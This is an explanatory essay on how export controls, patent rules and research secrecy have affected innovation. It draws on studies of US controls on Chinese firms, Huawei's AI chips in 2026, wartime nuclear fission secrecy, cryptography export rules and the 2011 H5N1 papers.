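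Baten, Bianchi and Moser tested whether losing patents discourages inventors by studying German invention after the United States confiscated German patents and licensed them out. German invention rose by 28% in the affected fields, perhaps because of competition from American firms. But the confiscation followed a world war, and German firms could reasonably expect to keep their patents in peacetime, so their response is weak evidence of how inventors would respond to a permanent rule.

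Earlier publication of patent applications did not reduce research spending either. Hegde and colleagues found that publicly traded companies with greater exposure to the law increased their research spending by 4%. In the working paper, that difference in exposure corresponds to publication about 16 months earlier. However, these companies kept the right to exclude competitors, and the law let them claim royalties from anyone who used a published invention before the patent was granted. This is good evidence that inventors can tolerate disclosure when the law protects their inventions.

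## Export controls on goods, technology and firms

Some export controls cover particular products, while others cut a named company off from nearly all American equipment, software and expertise. The United States has used both kinds against China, and two careful studies found opposite effects on patenting. Chinese companies that lost access to American goods in 2007 began to patent more, but companies the United States later blacklisted patented less.

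The Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, covers foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts 3,313 firms from 88 countries on it, about a third of them Chinese. Officials consider most requests to supply the Chinese firms under a "presumption of denial".

### Companies that lost American goods

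In June 2007 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for certain goods, software and technology if the exporter knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. The goods included machinery and electrical components that also had civilian uses. Many exporters couldn't tell which Chinese companies had ties to the military, so they avoided any sale that might break the rule. The department also offered vetted access, which let approved Chinese companies buy without a licence, but most companies could not meet the requirements for approval.

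A July 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 product groups, and officials dropped 18 of them after a public consultation. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the remaining 59 groups before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. It followed about 10,000 firms until 2013.

The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison firms. They found some replacements elsewhere, but their imports of these goods from all countries still fell by 55.4%. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and the number of inventors named on those applications by 30.4%. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1%, but patents on other subjects rose too, by 41.6%, so the firms were doing more than replacing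 the goods they had lost.

Chinese companies that made the controlled goods responded more narrowly. Those that supplied the affected firms filed 361% more patents related to the goods, with no clear increase in other patents. The rise started from a very low base and amounts to about seven extra patents a year for every 100 suppliers. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax records that began only in 2014, so some of these companies may have won their customers by inventing a substitute after 2007. That would exaggerate how strongly existing suppliers responded.

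The main result is more robust. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a closely similar one, the rises in patents and inventors remained statistically significant, though the rise in research spending did not. Copying probably doesn't explain the extra patents, because since 2008 Chinese law has barred patents on anything already known abroad, and the number of patents the Chinese office later granted also rose.

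A harder problem is that officials did not drop the 18 product groups at random. They considered each product's military value, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it. China's government may have wanted the militarily useful technologies and supported firms in those fields regardless of the rule. The two groups had similar trends in patenting before 2007, but that can't rule out a subsidy that began at about the same time as the rule. The response came mainly from private firms, which is some evidence against a state-led explanation, although the sample had too few state-owned firms for a good comparison.

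### Companies on the Entity List

In the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), Cao, de Nicola and colleagues found 182 Chinese firms from the Entity List in international patent records. Their main estimates cover firms that the United States listed between 2013 and 2019. They matched each with an unlisted firm in the same sector that had a similar patent history.

After being listed, firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison firms. The decline was 14.0% when Cao and colleagues weighted patents by how often later inventors cited them. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without American partners patented more overall, apparently because they filed in years when they would otherwise have filed nothing.

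Listing also affected firms that the United States had not named. Other Chinese companies in the same technical fields patented somewhat less, as did companies in fields that build on the sanctioned technologies. Companies in fields that the sanctioned technologies draw on patented more, which resembles what Liu and colleagues found among suppliers. If a chip designer can't buy American design tools, a Chinese toolmaker gains a customer, but a company that needs the designer's chips may have to wait.

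| | 2007 rule (Liu and colleagues) | Entity List (Cao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States restricted | 59 product groups | Nearly all American exports to named firms |
| Affected firms | Earlier importers of those products | Firms listed in 2013–19 |
| Comparison firms | Importers of 18 dropped products | Unlisted firms with similar patent histories |
| Change in patent applications | +41.3% | −9.9% |

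### Why the results differ

The 2007 rule mainly stopped shipments of goods, so Chinese engineers could still work with American colleagues on anything it did not cover. Listing disrupted joint research as well. Cao and colleagues found that listed firms then worked less with American inventors and more with inventors in advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea. Listed firms that had no American partners before listing behaved much like the firms that Liu and colleagues studied, so the two results are easier to reconcile than they appear in the table.

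This explanation also fits the evidence from universities, where Chinese scientists who lost American co-authors produced less top-level work. But firms with American partners may have depended on the United States in other ways, for instance by designing products around American chips. Losing those chips could then explain some of the decline. The China Initiative also discouraged joint research in those years. Cao and colleagues adjusted for changes that affected a whole sector, but that would not account for pressure on particular firms.

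Differences in ability seem less important. They help explain which firms adapted within each study. In the 2007 study, firms that already had patents increased their patenting most, and on the Entity List, firms in the top tenth of their industry lost less than others. But listed firms had filed far more patents than ordinary Chinese firms before the United States listed them, so greater ability should have made their result better rather than worse.

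Timing could matter more. The United States began listing many more Chinese firms in 2018, so Cao and colleagues could follow many of them for only a few years, and firms may need longer than that to replace an American supplier or partner. However, the firms affected by the 2007 rule started new research within two years.

The studies also counted different kinds of patents. Liu and colleagues included utility patents, which China grants for smaller improvements, while Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents, so some of the 41.3% increase may be minor improvements. Minor improvements can't explain all of it, because granted invention patents also rose after 2007. However, Liu and colleagues did not use citations to check whether the new patents were as valuable as the old ones.

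Cao and colleagues' findings on the Entity List are also not conclusive. Albertson and colleagues cite four studies that found more innovation, patenting or research intensity among Chinese firms after listing. The results for research intensity need particular care because it is usually measured as research spending divided by sales. Sales fell sharply, so the ratio could rise without any increase in research spending.

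Albertson and colleagues studied 149 listed firms and found that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36% on average. A firm whose revenue fell by 58% could halve its research budget and still report a rise of about a fifth in research intensity, the share of revenue spent on research (0.50/0.42 ≈ 1.19).

The firms shrank without becoming measurably closer to insolvency. But Albertson and colleagues included only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, so they would have missed any that closed quickly. The loss of revenue could also be smaller than it appears, because a listed company can move business to a new subsidiary that is not on the list, and the data don't show how often that happened. The average firm in the sample had about 640 employees before listing, so these figures are weak evidence of how listing affects a much larger firm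 such as Huawei, the telecommunications company that the United States listed in 2019.

### Costs to the country that restricts exports

Sellers lose money when export controls stop them from serving a customer, and the customer may find another seller. Crosignani and colleagues (2024), in a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. According to Albertson and colleagues, these suppliers also stopped selling to other Chinese customers and lost market value, profits and jobs. The Chinese customers made up for the loss with new suppliers in China and other countries.

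Trade in chips and chipmaking machines followed a similar pattern. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, used monthly trade figures from 2017 to August 2024 and found that American controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. Over the same period, other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11.5 billion a year. European Union exports rose by 139% and Japanese exports by 65%.

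Chinese companies that could no longer count on buying chips apparently bought the machines to make them. Some may also have been stockpiling before Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions in 2023, in which case the 66.2% partly reflects purchases made early. The American controls still had some effect abroad, because they also cover foreign products made with American technology. Taiwan, whose chip industry has close ties to the United States, was the only place in the study whose exports of chips and equipment to China fell.

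Chip companies show little sign of another possible effect of export controls, that lost sales leave less money for research. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared research spending at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after each set of controls. After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, spending grew by about 30% both at companies that said the listing affected them and at those that did not. After the chip controls of October 2022, it grew by 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others.

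The 2022 comparison is a poor guide to the effect of the controls. The controls covered the chips and equipment needed for AI data centres, so the affected companies also gained most from the AI boom. They might have spent even more if they had also been able to sell freely to China. The 2019 comparison is more informative because it came before the boom, though 30 companies are too few to detect a modest effect. Bonnet and colleagues also cite a study by Anwar and colleagues, which found that American suppliers of targeted products became less innovative. A small supplier with few other buyers may have to cut its research when it loses a large customer, while a company with booming sales elsewhere can absorb the loss.

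### Earlier embargoes and blockades

Governments have imposed controls together to try to stop foreign rivals from filling the gap. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic goods to communist countries, using lists they agreed on through a committee called CoCom. CSIS notes that the committee was already controlling transistors in the mid-1950s. The Soviet bloc responded partly by copying IBM's computers. It built the copies in large numbers from the 1970s but didn't catch up with American machines. Central planning also held back Soviet industry, so CoCom's controls were not the only cause of the lag.

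In 1999 the United States, acting alone, began licensing exports of commercial communications satellites as if they were weapons, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. A European manufacturer then developed a satellite without the restricted American parts, so Chinese rockets could launch it. American manufacturers blamed the rules for lost business, and in 2013 Congress allowed looser ones, though not for China. The satellite market was weak in the early 2000s, so it is difficult to say how much of the lost business was due to the rules.

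A blockade can also protect an industry from foreign competition while it learns. In a 2018 study that Liu and colleagues cite, Réka Juhász found that the disruption of trade between Britain and France during the Napoleonic Wars encouraged the French to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on industry. She compared French regions where the blockade gave spinners more protection from British yarn with regions where it gave them less. An export control gives producers in the target country the same sort of protection, even though it is meant to deprive that country. A Chinese company that once competed with an American supplier can now sell to customers who have no better supplier.

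### AI chips in late 2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them, and tightened the rules a year later. Huawei is now China's main designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Huawei's position in late 2026 shows that a control can limit what a country has in the short term while encouraging it to build a replacement.

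*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is a study of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on each building, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the buildings probably contain.

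They estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a chip that the American company Nvidia began to ship in 2022. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about an eighth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

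Production figures show a gap similar to the one between the two data centres, which could be misleading on its own because a country might spread its chips over many smaller sites. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. In the full report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips that year, equal to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million much more powerful chips, equal to about 23 million H100s.

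In 2026, Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. According to Epoch AI, much of Huawei's earlier production relied on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts, including processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The control has therefore taken years to have its full effect, and studies that cover only its first years would underestimate that effect.

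Meanwhile, the substitutes are improving. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the system was already serving large numbers of real users. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the model typically began to answer in 0.28 seconds and produced about 138 tokens a second.

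This matters because poor software has been one of the main reasons to avoid Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. A developer with enough Nvidia chips has little reason to spend months fixing Huawei's software. DeepSeek has now done much of that work for one model and published the code, but the code is for running a finished model. Training a new one requires many thousands of chips to exchange data quickly for weeks, so running a model successfully on Huawei's chips doesn't establish that developers can train one on them.

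Huawei also has plenty of customers. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. Guaranteed sales give Huawei and its suppliers money and a reason to expand, much as the blockade did for French spinners.

Chinese companies have also kept using American chips. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, estimated that the foreign computing power China accesses through cloud services equals about 1 million H100s, more than Huawei's entire output for the year. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it may already be out of date. According to the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and American AI companies moved in November to block chip smuggling,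 the renting of chips outside China, and the training of Chinese models on American models' answers.

The success of Chinese AI models is therefore weak evidence that Huawei has replaced Nvidia. Some of that success came from American chips outside China. If the new restrictions hold, the next generation of Chinese models will be a better test of what Chinese chips can do.

### Why more patents need not mean catching up

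An export control can lead a country to invent more and still leave it worse off than it would have been without the control. In the 2007 episode, the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison firms, even as their patents increased. Many of those patents may have covered ways to do without parts that the firms could previously have bought. Such inventions are useful, but they may only bring a firm back to where it was before the control. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the extra innovation led to lasting productivity gains.

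The country that imposes a control also keeps improving its own technology. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same two years, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a lead in total computing power that falls only by about half, from roughly 200 times to 100 times, if Huawei relies on Chinese memory alone.

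American and allied controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's can. Huawei plans to compensate with LogicFolding, a technique that stacks layers of processing circuits. A shortage should encourage this sort of invention, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to ship stacked chips made with a finer process.

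Even very fast growth takes a long time to close a large gap. Suppose that Huawei starts with 4% of Nvidia's output, that its own output doubles every year and that Nvidia's grows by half. These growth rates are invented. After t years, Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's would be

0.04 × (2/1.5)ᵗ

This would be about 17% after five years and 100% after a little over eleven. Over the first five years, the absolute difference between the two companies' output would grow more than sixfold. The control would seem to have failed if judged only by Huawei's growth rate, but to be working better every year if judged only by the difference in output.

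Both sides of the debate therefore have evidence. René Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm, has argued that controls force rival industries to develop, and DeepSeek's work on Ascend chips fits that view. Supporters of the controls reply that China's current chip shortage is large and that relaxing the rules would relieve it immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

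Such a sale would probably also weaken Huawei, because many of its customers would rather buy from Nvidia. The United States would be giving China more computing power now in exchange for slower progress in China's chip industry later. That would be a bad exchange if the main danger is what China could do with AI in the next few years, and a better one if the danger lies in the 2030s. The studies of patents and company accounts can't show which is more likely.

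## Nuclear fission, cryptography and H5N1 influenza

Case histories have no comparison group, so they can't measure the harm that a restriction prevents any better than patents and company accounts can. But they can show who held a dangerous piece of knowledge, who else wanted it and how those people eventually got it. The three cases below are nuclear fission, the American government's attempts to limit cryptography (the science of secure communication), and a 2011 request to cut details from two papers on bird flu.

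### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared from the start that someone would use it in a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

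Szilard learned in New York in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Only two groups were testing whether fission released any neutrons, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February, but said only that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

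The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to take part, and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted the plan would work.

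Joliot-Curie refused in early April. The American government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes his refusal to a single letter that an American journal had printed before everyone joined the agreement. Weart found more reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team expected that someone else would otherwise publish first and that they could then lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They knew of the plan only through two refugees of no great standing at Columbia. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany. An American news service had wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had already made their discovery, so it no longer seemed to be secret.

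On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that publication set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

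A successful pact might not have delayed those programmes for long. Fission was already public, newspapers were writing about atomic explosions, and two teams had made the crucial measurement within weeks of each other. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a similar judgement by the researcher Katja Grace that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success but probably made physicists more willing to accept censorship later.

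### The committee that withheld papers

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The US government's uranium committee did almost nothing about secrecy, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard first asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper from February 1940 on how a reactor might behave. He then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement that indicated graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep the result secret. German scientists later made a similar measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water but never got enough of it.

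This is probably the best example of withholding that delayed an enemy. Weart is right to say only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been far from a bomb, and it never spent as much on the problem as the United States did.

The gap in the system became obvious in June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley published a discovery without realizing that it pointed towards a new bomb material. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

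By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a way to close the gap. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he got its research council to set up a committee on publications and wrote to journal editors. Editors sent possibly sensitive papers to Breit, who circulated them to a small group of physicists and told the editors whether to print them. He promised authors that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original date. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on fission. The arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, but by then most physicists were doing war work and had little to submit.

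Like Szilard's pact, the committee had no legal power, but it needed far fewer people to agree. The British and French had already stopped publishing on fission, so a handful of American editors could close the remaining outlet. Opinion had also changed as the German army overran France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

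### How the silence gave itself away

In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's profile of him, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build its own. Flerov couldn't learn how to make a bomb from the missing papers, but he could infer that the Americans thought the subject worth hiding, which the computer scientist Steven Bellovin calls "the high-order bit" in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011).

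Bellovin suggests that Flerov's inference was arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision. That may be too strong, because Stalin had other sources. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies reported on British and American bomb work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own physicists. According to the introduction to a wartime letter by Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, both the scientists and the spies helped bring about the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943.

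People outside physics could also notice the censorship. *Time* magazine told its wartime readers that American scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. Fission had been one of the liveliest subjects in physics, so its disappearance was conspicuous and harder to hide than an obscure subject's would have been. Breit's committee could have disguised it only by printing a steady supply of harmless or misleading papers.

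### Spies and the Soviet bomb

Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, covers the Manhattan Project. The army vetted staff, censored their letters and told them only what they needed to know for their jobs. According to Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. But the scientists at Los Alamos couldn't make progress without talking across specialities, so their director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on regular meetings where they shared problems.

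Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists who knew a great deal, gave the Soviet Union extensive design information. The project's military head, General Leslie Groves, later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at stopping leaks to the press, allies and legislators than at catching spies. His admission appears in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-11* (2023), a set of responses by historians and lawyers to Wellerstein's book.

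The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Two of the reviewers, Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, read Wellerstein's evidence as showing that spying brought the date forward only a little, if at all. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein said that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's data to check and coordinate their own work, not as a blueprint. Even where they had full American details, they had to test their own materials, because Soviet solder and epoxies differed from American ones.

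Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States also published some of the knowledge in Smyth's official history, which explained the basic physics and how the project was organised. Officials judged that other countries already knew the contents, would soon discover them or didn't need them. Soviet scientists read the book avidly in translation.

### Secret from birth

In 1946 an official American report recommended controlling uranium and letting atomic knowledge spread. Congress instead restricted the knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of that year created a category called "restricted data", which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power, except what a new commission chose to release. A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act applies to one invention after an official has looked at it. Restricted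 data needed no such review, and even a physicist working at home with no government connection could create it. Lawyers came to call such knowledge "born secret".

Officials soon found that censoring an article under the rule confirmed that it contained real secrets, while approving one seemed to confirm that it was accurate. They settled on "no comment" as their usual response to private writers.

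In 1979 they abandoned that caution, and the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had written it using public sources such as an encyclopedia. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. According to *Time*, he reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, but a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

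The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. It ended because other people published similar information. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter on the subject in September, and the government gave up the case a day later, as Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. Officials suspected that scientists at government laboratories had helped the writers. Morland's article came out in November. No appeals court decided whether the government can own an idea that a private citizen has worked out.

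The case suggests that officials can struggle to tell whether a secret is still secret. "Nobody really knew, and nobody could know, what was out there," one Justice Department lawyer said shortly before the government dropped the case. The lawsuit also gave the magazine's editors the fight over censorship they had wanted, and it brought the article far more attention than it would otherwise have received. The hydrogen bomb secret has since reached the internet and children's textbooks, as Wellerstein describes in *From classified to commonplace*.

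### Secrecy or scarce material?

Eight decades after Hiroshima, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that the secrecy rules helped limit the spread of these weapons, at least indirectly. The law professor Karl Muth (2025), in *Open-Source Nukes*, mainly credits the scarcity of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb) and governments' careful guarding of it. He describes this as a minority view.

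Wellerstein's view is closer to Muth's. He considers sensitive information less important than treaties, diplomacy and export controls on hard-to-make components. He told D'Agostino that having the right documents usually didn't determine whether a country that tried to build a bomb succeeded. Enriching uranium takes large plants and skilled staff, which documents can't provide. He once said that the government could drop all its nuclear secrecy tomorrow without making the world measurably more dangerous, but in the book he is less sure and writes "I still don't know" about whether secrecy works.

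The history of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, makes it harder to choose between the two explanations. Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor, and his network later supplied Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea. Only Pakistan and North Korea built weapons, so the designs alone were not enough. But they were valuable enough to steal and sell because they helped buyers make the scarce material themselves. Secrecy about how to produce fissile material is therefore part of controlling that material, and is probably more valuable than secrecy about how a bomb works.

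The best argument for wider secrecy, as Wellerstein puts it to D'Agostino, is that it may add time and expense to a weapons programme, giving diplomats longer to stop it. He thinks the argument is reasonable but hard to prove. In the simple model of delay, harm begins when misusers get the knowledge. With nuclear weapons, harm can't begin until they also have the material, so a leak does much less damage and secrecy prevents less harm.

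That benefit is uncertain, but some of the losses are fairly clear. Political vetting kept talented people out of American weapons laboratories that were short of staff. Secrecy also discouraged public debate. Wellerstein believes secrecy helped the American stockpile grow as large as it did during the Cold War, because most people had no idea how many weapons there were.

### Codes discovered twice

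Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. In the United States, the work was done mainly by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Around 1970, James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that this might not be necessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, but GCHQ kept the work secret.

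The secret lasted only a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently arrived at the same idea, now called public-key cryptography, and published it in 1976. Three researchers at MIT, also working independently, found essentially Cocks's method in 1977. From then until GCHQ revealed its work in 1997, its secrecy concealed only that it had made these discoveries first.

Ellis later told Diffie, "You did more with it than we did." Academic researchers invented many new uses for the idea, and public-key methods now protect ordinary purchases on the internet. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GCHQ, which had different aims, and in 1973 few people had computers that could have used Cocks's method. But the same discovery is rarely made both in secret and in the open, and in this case the open version led to much more.

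The NSA tried to slow academic work on cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that discussing cryptography at international conferences might violate arms export law. The next year the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, but withdrew the order within months after protests. The NSA then asked for talks. A study group formed by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publication and that the agency be allowed to request changes but not require them.

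Bellovin judges that this system failed to stop or even slow research. It was formally similar to Breit's committee, but Breit's reviewers were fellow physicists who shared the authors' fear of a German bomb. Cryptographers, by contrast, were submitting papers to an agency that might want weaker codes so that it could read more messages. Many cryptographers also thought publishing would make people safer.

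### Encryption as a munition

The government had more power over products. Into the 1990s, American law treated encryption software as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. In practice, they could easily export only versions with short keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying possible values on spare computers. The 128-bit keys in versions sold in the United States had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

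The rules covered software but not printed books. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, therefore published its code as a book, carried copies to Europe and scanned them back into a computer.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish the code for Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper about it. As Mark and Scher recount, he argued that the licensing rules kept him from teaching his method or presenting it at conferences. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that code is speech, which made the licence requirement a prior restraint (a government bar on speech before anyone has heard it). In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him two to one, at least for source code, the version that people can read. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first.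 *Bernstein v. United States* is therefore not a binding precedent, and the constitutional limits on restricting software and research are still unsettled.

From January 2000, companies could export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single government review, and anyone could post source code publicly after notifying the government. Strong encryption was already available abroad, and American companies had complained for years that they were losing sales.

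Websites and browsers had been built to accept short "export-grade" keys from foreign users, and many still accepted them in 2015, fifteen years after the government dropped the export rules. That year, researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who can tamper with a connection tricks both sides into using an export-grade key and then breaks it. For FREAK, breaking a key took hours and about $100 of rented computing power. The rules were meant to weaken foreigners' security but ended up weakening everybody's, and the NSA's own website was among those affected.

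Cryptography also had defensive uses that its opponents underrated. In the 1990s, criminals often copied other people's mobile phones so that drug dealers could make anonymous calls. Bellovin notes that using cryptography to verify each phone's identity ended this fraud. He thinks the NSA has "won by losing", because widespread encryption helps it protect the country even if it makes spying harder.

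The NSA's supporters could reply that outsiders can't measure how much the export rules helped it read foreign messages. The rules probably did keep some foreign communications readable for several more years, which was their purpose for an intelligence agency. The weakness that FREAK exploited is public, but most of whatever the NSA learned from weak foreign codes is still classified.

### The bird flu papers

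H5N1 is a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it by 2011, but it rarely spread between people. That year two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, found that altered forms of the virus could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. Broad (2011) reported in the *New York Times* that this was the first time the American government had intervened this way in biomedical research.

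The board advised the health department, which passed the request to the journals, but the board could not stop publication. The request also came late, since Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference. The blog emptywheel pointed out that a news article had described key parts of the work in November.

Supporters of the request feared that an attack, or an accident in a laboratory that might copy the work, could start a pandemic that nobody could reverse. They thought even a small chance of disaster outweighed the benefits of publication. In an interview that Bellovin quotes, Fouchier answered that the experiments needed a specialist team and sophisticated facilities, and that terrorists had much easier options. He argued that public health officials needed to know which changes in wild viruses to watch for. He and his colleagues had listed more than 100 organisations and perhaps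 1,000 experts who ought to see the details, and he didn't believe that a secret could be kept once it was shared with more than ten people.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they extended to a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full. The American board changed its mind at the end of March, after seeing revised versions and hearing new evidence. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had implied, and officials had not found a workable way to give the missing details only to those who needed them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

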